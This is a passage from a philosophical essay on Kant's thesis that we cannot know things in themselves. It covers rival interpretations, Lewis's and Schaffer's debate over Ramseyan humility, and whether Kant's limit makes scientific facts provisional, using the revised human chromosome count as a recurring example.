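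His treatment of truth is a more serious problem. Sartenaer thinks a case can be made that nineteenth-century phrenologists, who read people's characters from the shapes of their skulls, knew things by the scientific standards of their day that they would not know by ours. He says that truth is not necessary for knowledge. So biologists in 1950 could have known, by the standards of 1950, that humans have 48 chromosomes. Sartenaer could avoid this consequence by adopting Lewis's Rule of Actuality. He could still say that science is an unusually strict context, and that the phrenologists were wrong but met the standards of evidence of their time.

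## Why did Kant hold that we cannot know things as they are in themselves?

Better evidence corrected both the human chromosome count and the neutrino measurement. Kant thought people also face a limit that better evidence cannot remove. He held that they can know a great deal about objects in space and time, but not what those objects are like apart from the human way of perceiving them.

Kant makes his main argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787). Scholars cite pages of the first edition with an A and of the second with a B, so A26/B42 is a passage that appears in both.

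### Intuitions, concepts and noumena

For Kant, an intuition is a mental state that presents a particular object directly, as when you look at the cup on your desk (A19/B33). A concept is general, so the concept "cup" applies to every cup. Human beings have intuitions of objects only when something affects their senses. Adams explains in *Things in Themselves* (1997) that Kantian concepts are rules for ordering content that intuitions must supply. Kant makes this point when he says that thoughts without content are empty and "intuitions without concepts are blind" (A51/B75).

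An appearance is an object as it can present itself to human senses, in space and time. A thing in itself is a thing considered apart from the way human beings can perceive it. Kant also distinguishes phenomena from noumena. Phenomena are appearances that people think of under certain basic concepts, such as substance and cause (A249). He uses "noumenon" in two senses (B307). In the negative sense, a noumenon is a thing insofar as our senses cannot present it. In the positive sense, it is the object of a different kind of intuition, an intellectual one, which would bring its object into existence by representing it instead of depending on the object to affect it. Perhaps God has such intuitions, but human beings don't, and Kant said we cannot even understand how they are possible. Things in themselves are noumena in the negative sense, so the term describes only what they are not.

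Many English translations use "knowledge" for both the German *Erkenntnis* (cognition) and *Wissen* (knowledge). *Kant on Cognition and Knowledge* separates them. In the sense that matters here, a person cognises an object when she combines an intuition with a concept, so that she can place the object in space and time and describe it in some definite way. She can cognise a house just by seeing it as a house, without judging anything about it. Knowledge is a kind of assent to a judgment in which she is convinced that the judgment is true and has reasons that would be sufficient for anyone (A822/B850). Opinion lacks both conviction and such reasons, and faith has only conviction.

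A cognition can also be a judgment, and such a judgment may be false (B83), but nobody can know something false. The biologist of 1950 cognised human chromosomes, which she had seen under a microscope. Her judgment that there were 48 was a false cognition, so it was not knowledge.

When Kant denies that we "know" things in themselves, he mainly means that we cannot cognise them. Theoretical knowledge must rest on cognition, so we have no theoretical knowledge of what they are like. But we can still think about them. Adams stresses that, in Kant's view, we lack the right intuitions more than the right concepts. The concepts "thing", "property" and "ground" are abstract enough to apply to anything, but without an intuition they have no definite object. Kant welcomed this result because it means nobody can prove or disprove by theoretical argument that God exists or that the will is free, which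 leaves room for a faith based on morality (Bxxx).

### The argument

Kant spreads the argument over many pages, but its core has five steps.

1. Human beings can cognise an object only if their senses can present it to them (A19/B33, A51/B75, A239/B298).
2. Space and time are the forms in which human senses present objects, and our representations of them do not come from experience (A22–25/B37–41, A30–32/B46–49).
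3. Space and time are nothing but these forms. They are not properties of things in themselves or relations among them (A26/B42, A32–33/B49–50).
4. So everything that our senses can present in space and time is an appearance (A490–491/B518–519).
5. So we cognise only appearances, never things in themselves (A30/B45, A239).

Kant applied this conclusion to the mind too. He thought that we perceive our own thoughts and feelings as a series in time, so each of us knows even herself only as she appears to herself (A37–38).

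The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* sets out two kinds of argument that Kant gives for the second step. One kind starts from our idea of space. To perceive two cups as next to each other and outside yourself, you must already be able to represent space, so you cannot have acquired that ability by comparing cups (A23/B38). And when people talk about many spaces, they mean parts of a single space (A25/B39), whereas individual cups are examples of the concept "cup", not parts of it. Kant concludes that our representation of space is an intuition rather than a concept, and that we have it a priori, that is, independently of experience.

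The other argument starts from geometry (B40–41). Kant thought it was necessarily true that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Measurement could not show this, since it covers only the triangles measured so far. He also thought the theorem was not true by definition, because the definition "a figure with three straight sides" does not include the sum of the angles. So geometers seem to know something substantial about every triangle anyone will ever come across, without having to examine them.

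Kant's explanation is that space is the form of our own sensing. A photographer who knows that her camera takes only black-and-white pictures knows in advance that none of them will contain red, whatever she photographs, because the restriction comes from the camera. Similarly, if our senses can present outer objects only in space, whatever they present will obey the geometry of that space, which we can work out by constructing figures in the imagination. Kant thought that if space belonged to things independently of us, we would have to learn about it from those things, and the truths of geometry would not be necessary.

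The geometrical argument depends on geometry being knowledge of this special kind, a premise many modern readers reject. The Kant scholar Henry Allison therefore gives more weight to the arguments based on what our idea of space is like, while the British philosopher P. F. Strawson treated geometry as central. If Strawson is right about that, the case for the second step is weak.

### The droplets behind the rainbow

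For Kant, "appearance" covers what science discovers about objects in space as well as how they look to us. He illustrates this with a rainbow (A45–46/B62–63). People see a coloured band in the sky, which a physicist explains as sunlit drops of water whose size, shape and arrangement do not depend on how they look to anyone. In the ordinary sense, the band is an appearance and the drops are the thing itself. But size, shape and arrangement are spatial, and Kant has argued that space is only the form of our sensing, so the drops are appearances too. What the physicist has learned about the rainbow is still true and important.

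A better microscope would not let us know things as they are in themselves. Kant accepted that some things are too fine for anyone to perceive, such as the magnetic matter that physicists of his time believed in, but he counted them as appearances because they are in space. The colour of a stained chromosome is like the colour of a rainbow, and the chromosome's shape and position are like those of the raindrops, which Kant also counted as appearances.

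Kant also insisted, in the second edition, that an appearance is not an illusion (B69–71). When biologists revised the human chromosome count from 48 to 46, they corrected a mistake about an appearance by examining appearances more carefully. On Kant's view there really are 46 chromosomes in a normal human cell, in the only sense of "there are" that a biologist needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* calls this side of his view empirical realism. Kant called the whole doctrine transcendental idealism.

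### Could space be both?

The photographer's pictures will contain no red whatever she points the camera at, so we can't tell from them whether the scene in front of her has any red in it. She might be photographing a penguin on snow, a scene with no red.

Critics have made the same point about Kant since the 1780s, and they call the possibility he seems to have overlooked the "neglected alternative". The nineteenth-century German philosopher Adolf Trendelenburg stated the objection most influentially. Even if space is the form of human sensing and we represent it a priori, things in themselves might also be in space. If they are, the second step is true and the third is false.

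Some recent defenders, including Lucy Allais and Marcus Willaschek, look for the answer in Kant's notion of an intuition. An intuition presents its object directly. It seems we can have an intuition of an object independent of us only when it is present and affecting us. But on Kant's account we have our intuition of space before anything affects us, so what that intuition presents cannot be a feature of independent things. This helps explain why Kant found no gap in his argument. A critic can still reply that things in themselves might have a feature that happens to match the space we represent, even though our intuition does not present it.

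Kant had a second argument, which he called indirect (A502–507/B530–535). He thought that people who treat the world in space and time as a thing in itself contradict themselves, because they can prove both that the world had a beginning in time and has an outer limit in space, and that it had no beginning and has no limit. If the world is an appearance, both conclusions can be false, because there is no finished whole, existing apart from our experience, that must be either finite or infinite. But few readers have found both sets of proofs convincing, and if either fails, there is no contradiction to escape. Some critics add that the proofs implicitly assume the idealism they are supposed to support. Even if the argument works, it may show only that the world we experience is an appearance, without settling whether things in themselves are spatial.

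A cautious Kantian could drop the third step and say only that we cannot tell whether things in themselves are in space. Our ignorance would then rest on a possibility that our evidence fails to exclude, like the possibility that you are a brain in a vat. A fallibilist could reply that people can know things without excluding every such possibility. Kant's own claim is harder to answer, because he says that our senses give us no picture of things in themselves at all, rather than one that might be mistaken.

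### What affects the senses?

The first step depends on the idea that objects affect us. In 1787 the German philosopher Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi asked which objects these are. He complained that he could not enter Kant's system without assuming things in themselves, but could not stay in it with that assumption.

If appearances affect us, then a chromosome under a microscope helps to cause the biologist's experience of it. But Kant often writes as if appearances exist only because people experience them, and nothing can help to cause something that its own existence depends on. If things in themselves affect us instead, then Kant is applying the concept of a cause to them, although he says that without an intuition such a concept "has no sense" (A239/B298). He also seems to know that things in themselves exist, that they affect us and that they are not in space or time, even though he calls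 them unknowable.

Kant's distinction between thinking and cognising partly explains how he can talk about things in themselves while denying that we can know them. He says that we can use the basic concepts to think about anything, but that cognition also needs an intuition (B166n). Beyond experience, the concept of a cause lacks "sense" because it no longer gives us a definite object, though the words remain intelligible. He also says that stating only what something is not isn't real cognition of it (B149), so he can deny that things in themselves are spatial without claiming to know what they are like.

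It is less clear what entitles Kant to say that things in themselves exist and affect us. He thought it would be absurd for there to be an appearance without anything that appears (Bxxvi–xxvii). Adams objects that if calling chromosomes "appearances" means only that they depend on our way of sensing, it does not obviously follow that something more real lies behind them. Kant can consistently think that things in themselves affect us, but his own account of theoretical knowledge makes it hard for him to claim to know it. How serious this problem is depends on what he meant by a thing in itself, which his readers have never agreed on.

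### Three ways to read the limit

Christian Garve wrote the first published review of the *Critique*, which J. G. H. Feder heavily revised in 1782. In the review, Kant's position was treated as a repetition of that of the Irish philosopher George Berkeley, who thought that bodies exist only insofar as minds perceive them. On this phenomenalist reading, objects in space exist because of our experiences. Kant was furious and replied that only the form of experience comes from us, while its matter, the sensory content, comes from something else.

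Kant's reply rules out extreme phenomenalism but not a moderate version, on which objects in space depend on our experience partly for their existence and entirely for their basic physical properties. One person's experience cannot settle what those properties are, since a tower may look round to one person and square to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a moderate phenomenalist should appeal to the most unified and lawful account that everybody's perceptions, taken together, would justify. This account comes close to an ideal scientific theory. It allows for objects that nobody perceives and for scientific error, since a biologist's count in 1950 could differ from what all those perceptions support.

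On the phenomenalist reading, something acts on us and supplies the content of our experience, but we cannot know what it is. We cannot even rule out by theoretical reason that it is God, as Berkeley thought. Jacobi's objection is also strongest against this reading, because appearances would have to cause the very experiences they depend on.

In the 1960s and 1970s a group of scholars argued that Kant was distinguishing two ways of considering the same objects, not two sets of objects. Kant writes, for example, that "the same objects can be considered from two different sides" (Bxviii–xix, note). Allison developed the best-known version of this two-aspect reading. He calls space and time epistemic conditions, meaning that people must represent objects in space and time to cognise them. A chromosome considered as an object for beings like us is in space. If we set aside the conditions peculiar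 to human beings and consider it simply as an object for some mind that depends on receiving objects through its senses, we are considering it as what Kant calls a thing in itself, and we can no longer say that it is in space.

James Van Cleve objects that considering something differently does not change its properties. If he is wearing shoes, he is not barefoot when someone considers him apart from his shoes. Paul Guyer similarly argues that an employer who ignores an applicant's sex should not conclude that the applicant has none. The most charitable answer is that Allison's Kant does not say that things in themselves lack spatial properties, only that it is not true of objects, considered in this more general way, that they are in space. But that claim is very weak, because it would hold even if every possible object were spatial, as Kant's opponents believed.

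Allison can reply that the objection assumes there is a way objects are independently of every point of view, which he thinks Kant rejected. On his reading, the chromosome has no hidden side that we fail to know, though our knowledge of it is knowledge for beings who sense as we do.

Rae Langton thinks that this loses something essential, because Kant writes as if our ignorance deprives us of something. In *Kantian Humility* (1998) she interprets things in themselves as substances with intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of its relations to anything else. Appearances are those substances' relational properties, such as their powers to attract and repel one another and to affect us. "Humility" is her word for accepting that we cannot know the intrinsic properties.

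Her argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* reconstructs, depends on the senses being passive, which means we can know a thing only insofar as it affects us. A thing affects us through its causal powers, which differ from its intrinsic properties and are not fixed by them. So we cannot learn its intrinsic properties from how it affects us.

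This reading handles Jacobi's objection fairly well. Kant can say that things in themselves exist and act on us, because that only describes their relations, and still say that we know nothing of their inner nature. But the argument has a gap, because, as Van Cleve points out, one property can be a guide to another without determining it. Smoke doesn't have to come from a fire, yet people learn about fires by seeing smoke. Langton needs a further reason to think that causal powers don't give us similar evidence of intrinsic properties.

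The text also poses a problem for Langton's reading. Kant denies that space is even a relation among things in themselves (A26/B42), whereas Langton takes spatial properties to be relational properties of those things. She has suggested that in such passages Kant means only relations that follow from the things' intrinsic natures. That may be right, but it is not the most natural way to read him.

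Her reading is the easiest for a scientist to accept. Physicists know exactly how strongly electrons repel each other, but if she is right, they don't know what an electron is like in itself, apart from anything it does.

### Lewis's version, without space

David Lewis, whose contextualist account of knowledge lets speakers ignore some possibilities, read Langton's book and said he cared less about whether humility was Kant's view than about whether it was true. In his paper "Ramseyan Humility", he concluded that it was true. His argument makes no claim about the nature of space and would work for any physics.

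Suppose scientists finish their work and have a complete, true theory. Suppose also that it mentions only two fundamental properties, mass and charge, and has only two laws. Things with mass attract one another, and things with charge repel one another. The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to rewrite such a theory without naming the properties. In the rewritten version, there are two properties. Things with the first attract one another, and things with the second repel one another. This version describes two roles and leaves open which property fills each.

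Lewis assumes that we can describe everything we could ever observe without using the theory's special names, except to talk about the roles. Any observation that supports the original theory therefore supports the rewritten version equally well. He also assumes that the laws of nature could have been different, so that the property that makes things attract might have made them repel, and vice versa. In a possible world where these two properties have swapped roles, things would behave exactly as they do here, and the rewritten theory would also be true. Since we could have no evidence of which of these worlds we live in, Lewis concludes that we can know that something fills each role but not which property it is.

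Lewis did not find this alarming and asked, "Who ever promised me that I was capable in principle of knowing everything?" Stephan Leuenberger takes it more seriously. In *Humility and Constraints on O-Language* (2010), he points out that scientific realists usually say that one aim of science is to discover the fundamental properties. If Lewis is right, science cannot achieve that aim.

One response is to deny that the properties could swap. Sydney Shoemaker holds that a property is just the causal powers it gives to things, so a property that made things repel each other could not be mass. Many philosophers who agree with him do so partly because the alternative makes properties unknowable.

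### Is this just the brain in the vat again?

Jonathan Schaffer, who defends the contrastive account of knowledge, accepts Lewis's picture of properties but not his conclusion. In *Quiddistic Knowledge* (2005), he argues that we can know quiddities, the intrinsic natures of properties, as well as we can know anything else about the world around us.

Schaffer points out that Lewis's argument has the same form as the sceptic's. Lewis and the sceptic both describe a world that we could not tell apart from ours, and infer that we do not know which of the two we live in. Nearly everyone thinks the sceptic's reasoning is flawed, and Schaffer argues that Lewis's must have the same flaw.

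Schaffer goes through the usual answers. Some philosophers say that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, and physicists' measurements of charge are reliable. Others say that people perceive real objects directly, in which case anyone who puts a finger in an electrical socket perceives charge. A contextualist can say that people speak truly when they claim to know that an electron has charge, as long as nobody in the conversation has raised the possibility of a swap. Lewis should have found this last answer attractive, but Schaffer notices that in the paper on humility Lewis instead treats a very demanding sense of "know" as if it were the correct one.

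Some of these answers carry over less easily than Schaffer suggests. One popular reply to the sceptic is that a real world of hands and tables explains our experiences better than the hypothesis that we are brains in vats. But a world in which mass and charge had always played each other's roles would explain everything just as well and as simply as ours, as Schaffer partly concedes in a note. Wilson also argues that scepticism about quiddities is much harder to avoid than scepticism about the external world.

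In *Quiddistic Knowledge, Quiddistic Belief*, Schwarz makes perhaps the most telling objection. The sceptic challenges beliefs that people already have, such as the belief that they have hands. But if Lewis's picture of properties is right, nobody has any beliefs about the natures that lie behind mass and charge. So there is no belief that could count as knowledge, either because a reliable process produced it or because the standard for knowledge was relaxed.

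Schaffer's own theory suggests a compromise. He says we can know that we live in our world rather than one where electrons behave differently, but not rather than one where two properties have always had each other's roles. On this account a physicist knows that electrons have charge but, as Lewis says, does not know which property plays the role of charge. Ann Whittle has proposed a more lenient account of what it takes to identify a property, and *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* replies that Lewis's strict account still captures one legitimate sense of "identify". Both can be right, since we may be able to identify someone by his job without being able to say who he is.

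Even if Schaffer has answered Lewis, he has not answered Kant. *Was Lewis a Kantian?* (2006) reports Langton's reason. A contextualist can help with Lewis's argument because it depends on alternatives that our evidence fails to rule out, and people may properly ignore these in some conversations. Kant's argument does not depend on such alternatives. Ignoring a possibility helps a person only if her evidence would be good enough with that possibility set aside. If Kant is right, someone who ignored every possible error would still have only the appearances her senses can give her.

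## Does Kant's limit make every scientific fact revisable?

Scientists say that their facts are provisional, and Kant's limit on knowledge may seem to explain why. On this view, final facts are out of reach, so people must make do with temporary ones.

### The argument from things in themselves

Kant's rainbow gives the argument its strongest form. Behind the coloured band a physicist finds drops of water, and later physicists find molecules in the drops and atoms in the molecules. Each time, an account that seemed to describe the thing itself turns out to describe how something deeper appears. Only an account of things in themselves could end the series, because nothing lies behind them. The argument then runs:

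1. Only facts about things in themselves are final, meaning that nobody could ever have good reason to withdraw them.
2. Human beings cannot know facts about things in themselves.
3. So every fact that human beings know is provisional.

Premise 2 is Kant's own, though Chignell notes in *Knowledge, Discipline, System, Hope* that Kant seems to allow some very general knowledge of things in themselves, such as that they are not in space. That knowledge is of little use to scientists, so it doesn't exempt any scientific fact from the argument.

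The argument fails at premise 1, which confuses depending on the human point of view with depending on the evidence people have so far. A chess bishop stays on squares of one colour for the whole game. This is true only relative to rules that people invented, but no discovery will ever give players a reason to withdraw the claim. On Kant's view the human chromosome number is also relative, because chromosomes are objects in space and space belongs to the human way of sensing. But that dependence is no reason to expect the next count to give a different result.

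Acquaintance with things in themselves would not guarantee finality either. Imagine people with an extra sense that showed them things in themselves, but as dimly as Painter's microscope showed him his cells. They would miscount them and later correct the count. Kant's God would make no such mistakes, but that is because his intellect creates its objects by representing them, not because those objects are things in themselves.

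Kant's limit also cannot explain why scientists revise one claim and keep another. The limit was the same before and after Tjio and Levan's paper, while the way of preparing cells changed. The old count of 48 chromosomes and the new count of 46 both describe appearances, so someone who knew only that people never know things in themselves could not have predicted that scientists would reject the first and keep the second. The limit would still hold if physicists finished their work next year and never changed another result.

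The rainbow example does not show that every scientific fact is revisable either. On Kant's view, the drops, their molecules and their atoms are all appearances, so a physicist who studies each in turn comes no nearer to things in themselves. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant argues that evidence from the senses cannot make a claim about what lies beyond them even slightly probable. He understood probability as partial certainty, which one could in principle complete with more evidence of the same kind. A biologist who has examined ten cells can examine a hundred more, but no number of cells would give her even part of a proof about things in themselves.

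So the argument shows only that scientific facts are facts from a human standpoint. Kant believed that, but "provisional" is the wrong word for this limit, because no one expects new evidence to change it.

### Why Kant expected corrections anyway

Kant did think that scientists would go on correcting their claims about nature, but his reason concerns experience, not things in themselves. He writes in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that experience teaches what is the case but not that it must be so, and that future generations will never run out of new things to learn from it (A1). In the second edition he adds that a rule based on experience has only "assumed and comparative universality" (B3–4), meaning that nobody has yet found an exception. His example is that all bodies are heavy, and the claim that human beings normally have 46 chromosomes is of the same kind.

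People who reject Kant's limit have the same reason to expect corrections. Isaac Newton thought that space exists independently of anyone's senses, which Kant denied. Yet one of his rules of reasoning in the *Principia* is to treat conclusions drawn by induction as true, or very nearly true, until new observations make them more exact or reveal exceptions. That is close to Gould's "provisional assent".

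Kant was equally cautious about explanations. He points out in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that people could prove a hypothesis from its consequences only if they knew that all its possible consequences were true, and nobody can check them all (A790/B818). A single false consequence, however, refutes it. Popper made this contrast famous a century and a half later.

Kant explains what makes a claim about appearances true or false without appealing to agreement with things in themselves. He holds that something is actual if the laws that govern experience connect it with what people perceive. He says, for example, that there could be inhabitants of the moon whom nobody has ever seen, and that this means people could come across them in the possible progress of experience (A493/B521). Many readers infer that, for Kant, every truth about appearances is one that people could know.

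Stephenson (2015), in *Kant, the Paradox of Knowability, and the Meaning of 'Experience'*, shows the trouble with holding that every truth about appearances is knowable. Suppose a cell that died in 1950 had 47 chromosomes and nobody ever finds out. Then it is true that *the cell had 47 chromosomes and nobody ever knows it*. But nobody could know that whole sentence, since anyone who knew the first half would make the second half false. So if every truth about appearances were knowable, no truth about appearances could remain unknown forever. That would be a serious problem for Kant, who wanted appearances such as raindrops to be real enough to have features nobody ever notices. The logician Frederic Fitch published the general form of this proof in 1963.

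Stephenson's solution is to read "experience" in these passages as something like a finished science, a complete and lawful account of everything in space and time, rather than what any person comes to know. Kant thought people could approach this account but never reach it. A claim about the dead cell can be true by that standard even if nobody ever knows it. On this reading, Kant does have a reason to say that science is never finished, because people always have more appearances to investigate. The final account they never reach would itself be an account of appearances.

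### What he thought nobody would have to correct

Kant holds that some claims are strictly universal, meaning they allow no possible exception. His examples are the propositions of mathematics and the principle that every change must have a cause. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he asks where experience could get its certainty if all the rules it depends on were empirical (B5). If experience might overturn every rule, including the rules for telling a real event from a shift in where one is looking, nobody could say what experience had shown.

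Kant's argument for the causal principle starts from that distinction. Someone looking at a house can look at the roof and then the ground floor, or the other way round, and she does not conclude that the house has changed. But someone watching a ship drift downstream cannot choose to see it lower down first. Kant argues that she can treat her successive perceptions as perceptions of an event only if she takes their order to be fixed by a rule, so that what comes later follows from something earlier. He concludes that people can experience events only if every event has a cause, and he thought this was the only possible proof of the principle.

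P. F. Strawson objected that Kant moves from one kind of necessity to another. If the ship really drifts downstream, anyone watching it must see the higher position before the lower one. It doesn't follow that the ship had to drift, or that anything caused it to. Many Kant scholars have tried to repair the argument, but the principle is much harder to prove than Kant supposed.

In the *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786), Kant reserved the term "proper science" for knowledge whose basic principles are certain a priori, and he said that a doctrine of nature contains only as much proper science as it contains mathematics. He called the chemistry of his day a systematic art because its principles came from experiment. He counted physics as proper science because he thought he could prove a priori that the total quantity of matter never changes, that a body stays at rest or in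 uniform motion unless an outside cause acts on it, and that action and reaction are equal.

By Kant's standard, neither the human chromosome count nor the common descent of species is proper science. Gould's notion of fact applies mainly to claims that Kant ranked below proper science. Gould thought mathematics was certain only because it is not about the empirical world, whereas Kant thought geometry was both certain and true of every object anyone could ever see.

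### Matters of fact

When scientists call a claim an established fact, they are judging how well it is supported. Kant instead applies the word to objects. In section 91 of the *Critique of Judgement*, he divides what people can know about into matters of opinion, fact and faith. A matter of fact is an object whose reality people can prove by reason, by their own experience or by a witness's. He includes the properties of geometrical figures and everything that history and geography describe. He also includes human freedom, because he thought it shows itself in what people do when they act on the moral law. God and immortality are matters of faith.

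For Kant, matters of opinion are objects that people could perceive in principle but never will in practice. His examples are the ether, a fine fluid that physicists believed pervaded all other matter, and rational inhabitants of other planets. He adds in a footnote that he is extending the word "fact" beyond its ordinary meaning, from what someone has actually experienced to what someone could experience.

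So Kant is classifying questions rather than their answers. The number of chromosomes in a human cell was a matter of fact in 1923 and 1950, and still is, because people can examine cells. That was true whichever number biologists accepted, and it did not help them choose between 48 and 46. Section 91 does not offer a theory of established facts.

The border between opinion and fact also moves as people become able to observe more. In 1781 Kant said he would stake everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets is inhabited (A825/B853). He was also sure that nobody would ever get close enough to another planet to see whether rational beings live there. Spacecraft have since flown past every other planet in the solar system and found no sign of them, so whether they live on those planets is no longer a matter of opinion in his sense.

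### Opinion, belief and knowledge

Kant deals with the strength of a person's grounds elsewhere, in the section near the end of the *Critique of Pure Reason* where he distinguishes knowledge from opinion and from faith (A820–831/B848–859). Some English translators translate *Glaube*, his word for faith, as "belief", but it is much narrower than belief in today's epistemology, because it covers only conviction on grounds that the believer knows would not suffice for everyone.

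Belief in this sense is justified by what a person needs to do. Kant's example is a physician who must treat a patient in danger without knowing what the illness is. He judges from the symptoms that it is consumption and treats the patient for that, though he admits that another doctor might judge better. Kant calls this pragmatic belief. It is much the same attitude Jeffrey had in mind when he distinguished betting on a hypothesis from accepting it.

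Kant thought betting was the usual way to measure such a belief. A man may state his view as if he could not be wrong and happily stake one ducat, a gold coin, on it. Asked to stake ten, he notices for the first time that he might be mistaken. This resembles the bank case, but Kant thinks the higher stake reveals that the man was less confident all along than he supposed, and does not suggest that it changes what knowledge requires. On this point Kant is closer to Nagel than to the contextualists.

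He also warns that a person cannot tell by introspection whether she is convinced on good grounds or merely persuaded, mistaking something peculiar to herself for a feature of the object. The test is whether her grounds have the same effect on other people. If everyone agrees despite their different characters, there is at least a presumption that the object explains the agreement. In the same sentence, Kant goes further and says that this proves the judgment true. The chromosome count shows that he should have stopped at the presumption. Dozens of biologists agreed on 48 because they shared a technique and an expectation.

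Kant gives better advice on what to do next, which is to find what caused the false judgment. Someone who can explain her mistake by what misled her, without appealing to any feature of the object, is no longer deceived, though she may still feel the pull of the illusion. Biologists did much the same when they looked for what had made 46 chromosomes look like 48, although part of their explanation, a narrowing in one pair, was a feature of the chromosomes themselves.

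Gould's provisional assent has no obvious place in this scheme. Opinion is too weak, since nobody who regards evolution as a fact thinks her grounds are inadequate. Pragmatic belief fits a little better, because scientists rely on accepted claims to do their work. But Kant's physician acts on poor evidence because he has no time to get more, while biologists have plenty of evidence that humans have 46 chromosomes. That leaves knowledge, provided the claim is true. Kant says knowledge is certain, but scholars disagree about how strong a certainty he meant.

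### Can a Kantian know something on evidence that might mislead?

In *Kant on Doubt and Error*, Kern (2021) takes Kant to hold that a person knows something only if they have a ground that guarantees its truth and recognise that it does. Such a ground excludes every doubt, so knowledge brings certainty. Kern also defends this view. She argues that without the idea of a truth-guaranteeing ground we could not make sense even of ignorance, doubt and error, because only someone who has a capacity to know, and knows that they have it, can fall short of it.

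This is an attractive account of error. A biologist who miscounts is using an ability badly, and she can call the result a mistake only because she understands what using it well would be. But the claim that her grounds guarantee the number when she counts well goes further. Even a careful count of well-prepared cells could in principle be wrong. The infallibilist therefore has to say either that such counts never give knowledge or that a successful count gives a guarantee that a careful but unlucky one only seems to give.

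Most Kant scholars read him as an infallibilist. In the *Jäsche Logic*, a handbook that a former student compiled from his lecture materials in 1800, he says that he holds what he knows to be "apodictically certain", even when it is merely an empirical truth. Chignell (2026), in *Belief, Sincerity, and Certainty in Kant's "Theodicy" Essay*, reports an argument by Christopher Benzenberg that also supports this reading. Kant seems to allow that an opinion can be as close to 100% probable as one likes. Knowledge needs stronger grounds than any opinion, so it needs grounds that make a claim completely certain. This would give Kant an easy answer to the problem of a hundred claims at 99%, but it would leave very few claims to combine, as infallibilism usually does. Lawrence Pasternack, who accepted the infallibilist reading, conceded that Kant may have been "a bit naïve" about empirical knowledge.

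Chignell defends a fallibilist reading of Kant, in which someone can have grounds for a false claim that would be sufficient for knowledge if the claim were true. Truth is therefore a separate condition. In his analysis, someone who knows that there is a rabbit in the garden has a good enough ground (such as seeing it), bases her judgment on that ground, would cite it if asked, and is right. By this account, a biologist in 1950 could have met every condition except truth.

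Chignell's best evidence is a remark, also in the *Jäsche Logic*, that "with knowledge one still listens to opposed grounds". Someone who recognised that her grounds guaranteed the truth would have no obvious reason to listen, as in Kripke's argument for ignoring contrary evidence. Pasternack answered that she might listen to make her knowledge clearer and more complete. Chignell replies that, in the passage Pasternack cites, Kant says certainty comes only after one has stirred up the opposing grounds. Some of Chignell's other evidence is weaker, especially students' notes from the early 1770s, a decade before the *Critique of Pure Reason*.

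Fallibilists still have to explain what Kant meant by certainty if it was not a guarantee of truth. *Kantian Fallibilism* (Chignell 2021) offers four models of certainty that are compatible with fallibilism, and Chignell's 2026 paper develops one, in which certainty is the inalterability of an assent. The 2026 paper relies on a lecture on metaphysics in which Kant reportedly distinguished two kinds of inalterability. An assent is objectively inalterable if we know that no weightier ground for the opposite is possible, and subjectively inalterable if we are convinced that nobody will ever have such a ground. Chignell takes the objective kind to mean that there is no foreseeable way for the opposing evidence to outweigh the evidence for the assent, so an objectively inalterable assent could still be false.

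On this model the biologists of 1950 had only subjective inalterability. They were convinced that nobody would find better evidence against a count of 48 chromosomes, but Tjio and Levan found it within six years. Objective inalterability, however, may demand more than Chignell wants. If a claim about appearances is false, then on Kant's account of truth something in the possible course of experience conflicts with it, so a weightier ground for the opposite is possible, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Taken literally, objective inalterability would then guarantee truth. Chignell's reading works only if Kant meant grounds that people could realistically expect to meet, and the lecture notes do not make this clear.

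Mileti Nardo (2025), in *Kant on the Feeling of Certainty*, approaches the question through two philosophers whom Kant read closely. Georg Friedrich Meier defined certainty as the consciousness of truth, so a person could imagine that she was certain of a falsehood but could not be certain of it. Christian August Crusius defined it as the state in which a person no longer fears that the opposite is true, because she finds that she cannot think otherwise. Kant objected to Crusius in 1764 that a feeling of conviction is an avowal, not an argument for a claim's truth. According to Mileti Nardo, Kant ended with a view between the two, on which certainty is both the necessity of an assent, given its grounds, and the feeling of conviction that accompanies the assent.

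That distinction suits the history of the chromosome count, in which people felt the same conviction in 1950 as they do now. It also places the necessity in the act of judging rather than in the thing judged. Höwing (2016), in *Kant on Opinion, Belief, and Knowledge*, proposes something similar about the puzzling claim that people can be apodictically certain of an empirical truth. Grounds for opinion permit a person to accept a claim, while grounds for knowledge rationally require her to accept it. If she sees a chair in the room, she ought to judge that there is one, although the chair did not have to be there.

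Gould's word "perverse" implies the same idea, that good enough evidence requires assent. If this is what Kant meant by certainty, he and Gould disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. But evidence can require a person to accept something false, as it arguably did in 1950, so the requirement alone cannot guarantee truth. Kern's reading of Kant needs more than Höwing's notion of necessity, and it is hard to see how counts or measurements could supply what is missing.

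### Geometry after Einstein

Kant was sure that experience would never overturn geometry. In 1915 Albert Einstein completed the general theory of relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. In curved space the angles of a triangle need not add up to 180 degrees. The theory predicts that starlight grazing the Sun will bend by 1.75 seconds of arc, about twice the figure Einstein had obtained in 1911, when he did not include the curvature of space. British astronomers photographed stars around the Sun during a 1919 eclipse, and their measurements favoured the larger figure. Experiments with radio signals to the Cassini spacecraft have since confirmed the effect of curved space to within a few parts in 100,000.

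A defender of Kant can say that people still imagine space as Euclidean, and that at the scale of a room nobody could notice that physical space departs from this. This is probably true, but Kant's explanation of how geometry applies to the world requires every physical object to obey the geometry that people construct in imagination, so the explanation is wrong if physical space differs from the space they picture.

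Physics has also challenged other principles that Kant thought certain. He thought he could prove that the quantity of matter never changes, but the Sun loses about four million tonnes of mass every second as it shines. In the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines exactly when a radioactive atom will decay. It is less clear whether this refutes the causal principle, because other interpretations restore strict causes, and the German philosopher Grete Hermann argued in 1935 that physicists can still trace the causes of a result after measuring it.

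The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who had attended Einstein's lectures on relativity, responded in 1920 with *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge*. He noticed that Kant used "a priori" to mean both true for all time and constitutive of the object. A constitutive principle is one that people need to say what they are measuring. Reichenbach gave up the claim to permanence and kept the constitutive role. For example, a planet's reported position has no definite meaning without a rule for connecting numbers with places, and Newton and Einstein used different rules.

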